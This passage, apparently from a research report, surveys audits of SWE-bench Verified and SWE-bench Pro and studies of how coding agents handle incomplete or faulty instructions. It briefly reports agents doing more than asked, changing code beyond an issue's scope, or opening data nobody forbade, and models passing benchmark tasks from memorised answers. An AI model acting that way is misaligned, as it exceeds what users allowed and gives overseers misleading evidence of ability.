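An issue therefore becomes an instruction that its author never meant to give. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers discussed it and decided to phase the setting out. Their test checks for a warning with their exact wording, including the version in which the setting would be removed. A colleague could have read the discussion, but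 an agent given only the issue could hardly have guessed the wording.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a correct solution. Three people reviewed each task, and one severe rating was enough to flag it, which OpenAI admitted was probably overzealous. The average reviewer flagged between about 13% of the issues as underspecified, if no two reviewers ever flagged the same one, and 38%, if they always agreed.

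OpenAI kept 500 tasks that had passed this review and called the set SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of them, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%, which works out to 82 tasks:

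- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Models keep failing tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, so faulty tasks are overrepresented in such a sample. The other 362 tasks are probably much better, since o3 solved them consistently. If none of them has a fault of this kind, the rate for the whole set is 82 in 500, or about 16%, which is still high for tasks that three reviewers had each approved.

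### A function name that nobody mentioned

One of the 82 faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user included a short example and asked for "a : String" to appear in the diagram.

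The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention this name, but the tests load the function by name. If an agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function with that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

This requirement is too narrow, like the refund rule about the "Cancel" button. The user needed correct diagrams, but the tests accept only one way of producing them. The agent also cannot see the rule about the function name, whereas the shop's programmer could read the rule about the button.

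The issue was a fairly good instruction. It described the problem, gave an example and stated the expected result. A user who got correct diagrams would have had no reason to care what a function was called. The error was in the acceptance test, as it was for most of the faulty tasks in the 2026 audit. The audit is therefore better evidence that agents' work is hard to check than that people write bad requests.

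Some requirements were also missing because of how the benchmark was built. For example, the developers of SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three reported problems with a single change. The SWE-bench task based on that change gives the agent only one of the reports but uses the tests for all three. Models often fixed the problem in that report but failed the tests for the other two. Each report could have been clear to the developers who received it.

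Models sometimes pass a faulty task because the answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from a later version of Django. High scores on a benchmark therefore don't prove that its instructions were complete.

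### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that people switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%).

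OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The examples here apply them to the online shop.

| Type of fault | Example | Is the instruction at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests look for a function called `send_refund`, a name the instruction never gives | No |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require a refund within 14 days, but the instruction gives no deadline | Yes |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check that a refund arrives but not that the amount is right | No |
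| Misleading prompt | The instruction says 40 days and the tests require 14 | Yes |

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Subtracting those tasks leaves roughly 23 to 25% of the benchmark with one of the other three faults. That range includes tasks with overly strict tests, so the share with faulty instructions must be lower.

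An instruction can also leave something out without being faulty. The investigating agents could read the project's code, and OpenAI wanted them to separate true gaps from ambiguity that nearby code would resolve. For example, if every other deadline in the shop's software counts calendar days, a programmer can reasonably assume that "14 days" does too.

Models can pass some "broken" tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of those. Low-coverage tests probably explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory of the original code could explain others.

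OpenAI ran this audit, and it benefits if people blame its models' failures on faulty tasks. But the outside engineers found more broken tasks than OpenAI's agents did, and the company had to retract its recommendation as a result. The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

Some evidence from outside the company supports this. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, some of which require exact class names. The firm Datacurve also reported in May 2026 that tests in SWE-bench Pro had rejected valid solutions.

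### Developers specify as they go

Recorded sessions are closer to ordinary use because they contain requests that people wrote for an agent. Developers in these sessions rarely give a complete specification at the start. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the AI assistants in the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The developers had published their chat histories along with their code. Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code, and 7.2% told the assistant that its code ran but was not what the developer wanted. Some messages fell into more than one group.

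*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found a similar pattern among developers whom researchers observed working on real issues with an agent. The developers used an average of 8.2 prompts per issue, and in 52% of their requests for code, they asked the agent to refine its earlier changes. They also had unwritten knowledge that would have helped the agent, but it was hard to know when and how to share it.

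This evidence doesn't show that half of all first requests are faulty. It can be quicker to ask for a login page and adjust it than to describe every detail in advance. Requirements also change for good reasons. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues had added a field to one part of a program and asked the assistant to update another part to match. The original request could not have mentioned a field that didn't exist yet. Boehm's IBM figure for changing requirements also doesn't separate errors from legitimate changes.

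*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), another large collection of recorded sessions, has a similar limitation. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users responded to about 46% of prompts' results by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, so users probably discovered most gaps in their instructions after it had acted.

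The category of "correction" in SWE-chat covers at least three situations:

- The user supplies information that was missing from the request.
- The agent misunderstood a clear request, and the user repeats it ("I said X not Y").
- The user has changed their mind ("actually, let's do X instead").

Only the first is clearly a requirements error. A language model also assigned the labels. In 100 test cases, it matched human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 and on the exact kind of pushback in 67.

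Baumann and colleagues measured changes of mind separately, by labelling each session with the user's main style of working. They labelled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. Because each session got only one label, a user who changed direction once but spent most of the session correcting details would not have been labelled a mind changer.

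### Who was responsible for the misunderstanding?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to counting faulty instructions. It used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer objected to what an agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 breakdowns. The model then labelled the cause of each breakdown, sometimes giving more than one.

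| Cause | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Impossible to tell from the conversation | 26.9% |
| The instruction was underspecified, ambiguous or inconsistent | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% |
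| The agent's usual habits overrode an explicit rule | 2.4% |

Agents failed to follow clear instructions more than twice as often as developers gave unclear ones. But if faulty instructions also caused every breakdown whose cause is unknown, their share of breakdowns would rise from about 15% to 42%. The cause labels are also uncertain, since the model matched the experts' agreed answer in 72 of 100 cases, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65.

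Faulty instructions were a more common cause when the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages with buttons to move between them, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. Contradictory instructions made up only 0.11% of breakdowns in an early round of labelling, so the researchers merged them with underspecified ones.

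About 2,500 breakdowns had a faulty instruction as a cause. If each occurred in a different session, they affected about 12% of sessions. The true share is lower if some sessions had several, but higher if the search missed many breakdowns or if faulty instructions contributed to some of those with unknown causes.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a breakdown. In sessions where developers typed instructions at a command line, Tang and colleagues found about one breakdown per 20 user messages. Many of those sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, where Baumann and colleagues found pushback after nearly half of prompts. Part of the difference is that Tang and colleagues could count several complaints about the same mistake as one breakdown. They also kept only cases with clear evidence, whereas the SWE-chat figure includes ordinary changes of direction.

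The studies also share much of their data, so their estimates are not independent. Both papers by Tang and colleagues use chat histories from the same export tool, and the second adds 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. All the studies leave out private company projects, and developers who publish their conversations with an agent may write better or worse instructions than those who don't.

### The same request with different agents

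Giving several agents the same request helps separate the user's mistakes from the agents'. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 109 tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions. Each agent starts with the original user's first message. A language model then plays the user, raising the original user's later requests and objections when the agent's progress makes them relevant. Four people who compared real and simulated conversations could not reliably tell them apart.

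Wu and colleagues counted the corrections each agent needed, counting a hint as a fifth of a full correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 1.38 per task and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17. Among the seven models, those that completed more tasks generally needed fewer corrections.

MiniMax-2.7 needed 57% more correction than Claude Opus 4.8 even though both started from the same messages, so the number of corrections in a session is a poor measure of how faulty the instruction was. A stronger agent may write better code, or it may be better at guessing what the user left out. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how many of the remaining 1.38 corrections came from gaps in the request.

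Wu and colleagues drew the 109 tasks in SWE-Together from 11,260 sessions. They excluded sessions for many reasons, such as private code or work that depended on a live website, so the share they kept, just under 1%, does not measure how many instructions were good enough to use. They also favoured sessions with clear goals and checkable outcomes, so the benchmark includes few ambiguous requests. Ordinary instructions may well have more gaps.

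### Errors that leave no trace in the conversation

Counts of corrections can miss faulty instructions because users may fix the code themselves or give up instead of objecting. In SWE-chat, users deleted about 30% of the code that agents had written before saving a final version, and the logs don't record why. If a user abandoned all of the agent's work, the session might never have entered the dataset.

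A count of missing details would have the opposite problem, because some gaps don't matter. If the developer who asked for pagination had been happy with either kind of list, the request would have been just as vague, but the agent could not have made the wrong choice. A reviewer who reads only the request can't tell whether the user has a preference. This is another reason to be cautious about the 38.3% of SWE-bench issues that reviewers flagged as underspecified.

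Wrong and overly narrow instructions are the hardest to count. If the shop's owner types "40 days" instead of "14" and the agent builds exactly that, the owner may be satisfied and end the session. Customers would complain months later, and nobody would add their complaints to the log. Tang and colleagues had no separate category for clear but mistaken instructions, and the conversation would rarely reveal them.

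## What does a faulty instruction cost when an agent carries it out?

Researchers usually measure the effect of a faulty instruction by giving an agent an instruction with something missing and checking whether the result passes a set of tests. Some also record the cost of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their results allow a comparison between the tasks an agent fails because of missing requirements and those it fails because of bad code, which few studies of human projects allowed.

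### A hundred freelance jobs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the clearest comparison in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each job had cost the client at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the messages between client and freelancer and identified 512 requirements that mattered for delivery, about five per task. Two people with industry experience then checked the tasks.

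The agent starts with an incomplete request and some files. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client. It has the full requirements and answers the agent's questions, but it volunteers little. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client asks which part to discuss first. A second copy of Luna checks every reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. Once the agent decides it has asked enough, it writes the software without further contact with the client. The agent passes the task only if its program passes every acceptance test.

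This client is probably more reliable than a real one, because real clients rarely have anyone to catch their mistakes. The checker sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 replies, and nearly half of those were wrong in the first draft and right in the final one.

Li and colleagues tested two of their models under three conditions: no contact with the client, the usual round of questions, and complete requirements from the start.

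| | No contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Without the client, both models failed nearly every task. Asking questions recovered 43 of the 69 points between Luna's worst and best results, and 34 of the 66 for Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chance can't easily explain any of these gains. The smallest, Luna's 26 points from complete requirements, has a 95% interval of 14 to 37 points.

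Li and colleagues also ran seven other models with the usual round of questions. Across all nine, the client had fully explained an average of only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent stopped asking. The agents worked out some of the others from the files or guessed them. They also later answered incorrectly on 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

### Missing requirements or bad code?

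Missing requirements caused Luna to fail 69 of every 100 tasks, and it failed 25 even when it had all the requirements. For Flash, the figures were 66 and 29. By this count, missing requirements caused two to three times as many failures as all the problems that remained when the requirements were complete.

The gap is wider if we count individual requirements instead of tasks. Luna missed 7% of them when it had complete requirements, and a further 56 percentage points without the client. The second figure is about eight times the first, and for Flash the ratio is about six to one. Counting tasks understates the gap because a task fails if one requirement is missed, and missing more doesn't change the score.

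The two losses also overlap. Luna passed only 6 tasks without the client, so of the 25 tasks it failed with complete requirements, it had also failed at least 19 without them. Better coding alone would probably have turned few of those failures into passes.

These ratios still overstate the harm done by gaps in ordinary instructions. One reason is that the hidden details include interfaces, meaning how to start the program and the format of its inputs and outputs. Suppose an agent builds a refund service that pays the right amount on the right day but reports it in a field called `refund_amount`, while the tests require `amount_refunded`. A real client could have the field renamed in a minute, but in the benchmark the whole task fails. The benchmark audits found the same problem with function names that no issue mentioned. Li and colleagues told the agents to ask about interfaces, but agents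 without a client had no one to ask. Each of the 512 requirements comes with its own interface details, so the scores can't show whether a failure came from a missing name or a missing business rule.

Li and colleagues also chose jobs in which the first request was incomplete, so their experiment can't show how often people leave such gaps. It measures how much harm the gaps do when an agent cannot ask about them. Freelancers normally can ask, and in the original conversations about 69% of the requirements that clients added after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

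Finally, only two models, Flash and Luna, were tested in all three conditions, and they were among the weakest of the nine. After asking questions, the models passed between 39% (Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of the tasks, with Luna tied for second-last. A stronger model might fail fewer tasks because of missing requirements, since it guesses better, or fewer because of bad code, since it programs better, so the ratio could be higher or lower.

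After the questions to the client, a separate copy of each agent had to explain all 512 requirements, so the explanations did not affect the copy that wrote the software. The next table shows the requirements whose tests the software failed, grouped by whether the agent had explained them correctly.

| Model | Failed, though explained correctly | Failed, and explained incompletely or wrongly |
|---|---|---|
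| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.8% | 15.4% |

The first column shows that, in all nine models, the agent could explain but did not correctly implement 6 to 8% of requirements. The strongest models were ahead mainly because they failed fewer of the requirements that they couldn't fully explain. As a result, about two-thirds of Astra's failures look like coding errors, compared with about a third for Luna and Flash. If this pattern holds, gaps in understanding will make up a smaller share of failures as models improve, even if their coding does not.

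This evidence is indirect, because asking an agent about a requirement also reminds the agent of it. One task required an error when the program received malformed historical data. When asked, Luna explained this rule correctly, but its program turned the bad data into an empty list and kept running. The agent may have understood the rule but not thought of it while coding.

### Finding the first wrong step

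Li and colleagues changed what the agents knew, whereas Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, kept the instructions as they were and searched the records of failed runs for the point where each went wrong. They used 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects, made up of 113 bug fixes and 50 new features.

For each task, AI models compared the original issue with the change the project's developers eventually made. They listed the points missing from the issue, an average of 4.5 per task, and wrote a workable plan. Two of the researchers reviewed every list and plan. One issue from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, described a bug in which importing tab-separated files removed spaces even when the user had turned that option off. The issue omitted the requirement that comma-separated imports stay unchanged.

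Zhou and colleagues then paired three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode) with six models and ran each pair twice on every task. When a run failed, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the run's record with the list and the plan and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. Its assignments matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

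| Outcome | Share of all runs, from the lowest pair to the highest |
|---|---|
| Solved | 17.8–49.7% |
| Failed on requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Failed on planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Failed on coding | 7.4–37.4% |

These are shares of all runs, including the successful ones. On average, agents solved 31.5% of the tasks and failed on requirements or planning in 46.7%, so those two stages account for about two-thirds of the failures. For most pairs, requirements failures were the largest group.

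The method favours that result. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the method counts the failure under requirements because that stage comes first. Models also drew up the list of unstated requirements partly from the developers' finished change, so the list reflects hindsight.

An agent can also fail on requirements when the instruction wasn't at fault. An agent that changes how comma-separated files are imported has gone beyond an issue that mentioned only tab-separated ones, and a careful programmer might have avoided that without being told. Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could recover unstated requirements from the project itself, and the agents had nobody to ask. Their figures therefore combine failures caused by gaps in the request with failures caused by careless reading of it.

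Two agents using the same model on the same issues can fail for different reasons. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%. But Codex failed on requirements in 26.4% of runs and on coding in 23.9%, while Claude Code failed on requirements in 40.5% and on coding in only 7.4%. Much of the share of runs that fail on requirements can therefore depend on the software around the model.

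Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the necessary information each agent had covered, according to the record of its run. Agents did best on the overall intent of a request and worse on details close to the code. Claude Code covered 54% of the points about code structure and naming, and Codex covered 42%. Coverage of the plans fell in the same way as the details became more specific:

| Agent | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and checks | Tasks solved |
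|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

OpenCode covered far less of the plans than the other agents but solved slightly more tasks. The difference in coverage may partly come from how much each agent writes down as it works. An agent can make the right change without describing it, so low coverage is weak evidence that it lacked the information.

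### Instructions that nobody needed

If missing requirements do so much damage, people might write everything down. Many already leave standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which typically describes the project, its tools and its conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. All three changes in success rate could be due to chance, but the increase in cost from the model-written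 files was too large for that.

The agents did act on the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Two OpenAI models used 2 to 22% more reasoning tokens, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that extra instructions make a task harder. The increase could equally mean that the agents had more steps to carry out.

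*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller ablation, also found no benefit in three Python projects, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

Some instructions called "unnecessary", such as a project's naming rules, may matter a great deal to its developers. The tests give no credit for following those rules because they only check whether the program works. The files also had little to add on the 138 new tasks, because an AI model had written detailed task descriptions to remove any gaps.

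Even if the reported increase is taken at face value, an unnecessary instruction costs little compared with a missing one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a file added 15 to 18 cents to the $1.15 cost of one of the new tasks. That covers only the agent's work, however. If an unneeded requirement leads to an unneeded feature, like the split transactions in Beck's insurance system, somebody has to maintain it.

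### When the requirements arrive late

Users often supply requirements a few at a time. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects an agent by running the same 75 tasks in two versions, with the same final checks. In one, the agent had the full requirements at the start. In the other, a simulated user opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and added requirements along the way. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this user on the most common type of developer in SWE-chat, whom they call the "Expert Nitpicker".

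The costs per solved task in this table come from dividing the average cost of a run by the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model | Solved, full requirements at the start | Solved, requirements added gradually | Cost per solved task, full requirements | Cost per solved task, added gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $10 | $44 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $6 | $40 |
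| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $9 | $43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $14 | $33 |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when the requirements came gradually, and each solved task cost between two and seven times as much. This looks like a small version of Boehm's curve, but most of the drop may have little to do with how late the requirements came. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral user who passed on the requirements more readily, sometimes giving most of the details in the first message. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved only 29.3% of the tasks with this user, a drop of about 19 and 21 points respectively. With the nitpicking user, their scores fell another 4 and 7 points.

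Something else about the conversation must therefore have hurt the agents' results. The simulated user may have garbled or left out details that were clear in the original task. When GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, about 12% of the labels were for requirements the user never passed on. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third, and misunderstandings made up 14%. Forgetting is a problem with gradual instructions that differs from rework, because the agent received the requirement in time but lost track of it.

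Li and colleagues found something similar when they let agents ask the client questions during coding as well as before it. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The agents also explained the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. An agent that can ask at any time may also put off important questions or never ask them.

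Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, directly controlled when an agent received missing information. They removed a piece of information from each task, prevented the agent from asking about it, and sent it as a message after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions it normally needed. One example message says that the output should be in CSV, a common format for tables. The next table shows some of their results for coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, given as the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

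| What was missing | Never sent | Sent at 10% | Sent at 50% | Sent at 90% | There from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| A rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Where to find an input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the coding tasks, early information was usually better, but late information still helped. These results don't support the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that information arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. The claim does fit some of their other tasks, which mostly involved looking things up with various tools. When the goal was missing from those tasks, agents succeeded in 78% of cases if it arrived 10% of the way through and 39% if it arrived 70% of the way through, about the same as if it never arrived.

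The coding figures are rough because each row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. In two rows, agents did better when information was sent at 10% than when they had complete instructions, probably by chance or because a separate message is harder to overlook.

Gulati and colleagues also counted wasted actions, meaning steps the agent took before the message but didn't take when it had full instructions. On the coding tasks, the count rose from 0.7 when the message came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. That is about 15 times as many, but the agent had taken about nine times as many actions by then, so most of the increase reflects how much work it had done. Some of the wasted steps may also have been useful exploration, and Gulati and colleagues treat their count as an upper limit.

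### The price of a late repair

None of these studies measured the cost of delay, and no other study that measures it for coding agents has come to light.

A few papers come close to answering this question. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) follows agents through chains of up to 20 requests on the same code. Agents failed later requests more often when the existing code had more unfixed defects. But those requests also came late in runs that were already going badly, so the defects may not have caused the failures. The cost estimates also don't cover the whole repair. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to 189 files that used $2,430 worth of model time over three days. It repeats the traditional argument that fixing a mistake in the specification means editing a paragraph, while fixing it after the agent has written the code takes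 a set of linked changes. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much more expensive the later fix is.

A success rate can't supply the ratio either. When a human team finds a requirements error late, it normally keeps working until the software is right, and the extra hours are the cost of the delay. An agent in a benchmark stops when it judges the task finished, and if the program is wrong, the researchers record a failure. That record doesn't show whether another ten minutes and 50 cents would have fixed the program or whether the agent would have had to start again. These experiments therefore capture only part of the cost sum for human repairs. They include some of the agent's work on the dependent pieces, but not the hours people spend on diagnosis or the harm the error does before it is fixed.

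The extra work caused by a faulty instruction would not be especially hard to measure. Researchers could plant the same error in many copies of a task, such as a refund deadline of 40 days when the owner needs 14, and reveal it before coding in some copies, halfway through in others, and after delivery in the rest. Each agent would then work until its software passed the same tests, while the researchers recorded the tokens it used and the time people spent helping. They could also repeat the experiment with planted coding errors to compare the two kinds of mistake at the same stage.

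## Do coding agents notice that an instruction leaves something out?

Missing requirements do less damage if an agent asks about them before it builds on a guess. Agents passed many more tasks when Li and colleagues let them question a simulated client, but they had explicit orders to clarify the details that mattered for delivery. An agent without such orders has to get through four steps, shown here with the online shop's refund rule:

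1. It notices the gap. "Refund within 14 days" could mean calendar days or working days.
2. It judges that the gap matters. The two readings give different deadlines, and the law may allow only one of them.
3. It asks a question that the owner can answer. "Do weekends count?" takes seconds, but "Which date library should the scheduler use?" may mean nothing to the owner.
4. It uses the answer in both the code and the tests, and doesn't lose track of it an hour later.

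An agent that doesn't ask about a gap in its instructions may have missed it, or may have noticed it and decided to guess. Most experiments record only whether the agent asked, so their results don't distinguish between these two failures.

### What four benchmarks test

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shortens each issue, mostly by cutting code samples and error messages. GPT-4o also plays the user and answers questions using only the original issue and a list of the files that need changing.

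For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people plant three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. Half are coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and half are database queries. Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on each version to see whether the deletion made any difference.

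*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. In each version, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Nobody answers the agents' questions.

| Benchmark by | Steps it tests | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Noticing, asking, using the answer | 2024 to mid-2025 |
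| Pu and colleagues | Judging whether the gap matters, asking, using the answer | Late 2025 |
| Trinh and colleagues | Noticing during the work, asking | Early 2026 |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the agent asks at all | Mid-2026 |

Newer models have replaced those from 2024 and 2025, so the older models' scores are out of date. They still show how a model can succeed at one of the four steps and fail at another.

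### Noticing the gap

Unless they were encouraged to ask questions, the older agents almost never did, even when most of an issue was missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave each agent either a complete issue or a shortened one and recorded whether it asked a question in its first three turns. In this table, a false alarm is a question about a complete issue, and a miss is a failure to ask about a shortened one.

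| Model | Told it may ask: false alarms | Told it may ask: misses | Told asking is critical: false alarms | Told asking is critical: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When told that asking was critical, Llama asked questions on about 93% of the complete issues and 94% of the shortened ones, so whether it asked barely depended on whether anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best models in the group at programming. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger wording. The gaps in this test were also easier to notice than most real ones, because the shortened issues were missing more detail than vague issues usually are.

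In tests by Trinh et al., the newer models could use a tool to ask a simulated colleague questions. The next table gives the results on coding tasks, where a model passes one if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with everything explained | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that concerned a planted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
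| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

These pass rates make the models look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because the average task had almost four gaps and the agent had to resolve all of them to pass. An agent with a 36% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in about 2% of attempts (0.36⁴), and even one with an 80% chance would miss at least one in more than half of its attempts. The share of gaps resolved is more informative, and for these models it was between about a quarter and a third. That share includes contradictions, which made up 22% of the planted gaps. The paper's text gives slightly different pass rates, such as 12% for the best model on coding tasks.

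On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that gaps in coding tasks are harder to recognise because general programming practice nearly always offers a plausible default. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that agents grasp the overall intent of an issue better than its unstated details about data and code structure.

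Agents also can't find most gaps just by reading the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the databases, but only 11% when it had just the text. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems complete until the agent looks for a definition of "quick" and finds none. A single round of questions before work begins would therefore miss many gaps.

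### Ambiguous wording is easier to overlook

In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked for clarification in 32% of runs when the goal was missing and 13% when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail altogether may have made the gap easier to recognise.

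Missing constraints were the exception, since agents asked about them in only 5% of runs. An agent with no goal has to stop because it has nothing to build, but a missing prohibition doesn't interrupt its work. If nobody tells the agent to stay out of the customer records, it can open them normally and finish the task.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for running and deploying software, similarly argues that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates. If three servers have failed and the instruction says "restart the server", the agent can ask which one.

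### Judging whether it matters

Pu and colleagues sorted their incomplete tasks by how agents performed without the deleted information. Of the 100 coding tasks, 31 had a critical deletion, meaning agents always failed, and 35 had a harmless one, meaning agents always succeeded. The other 34 had mixed results.

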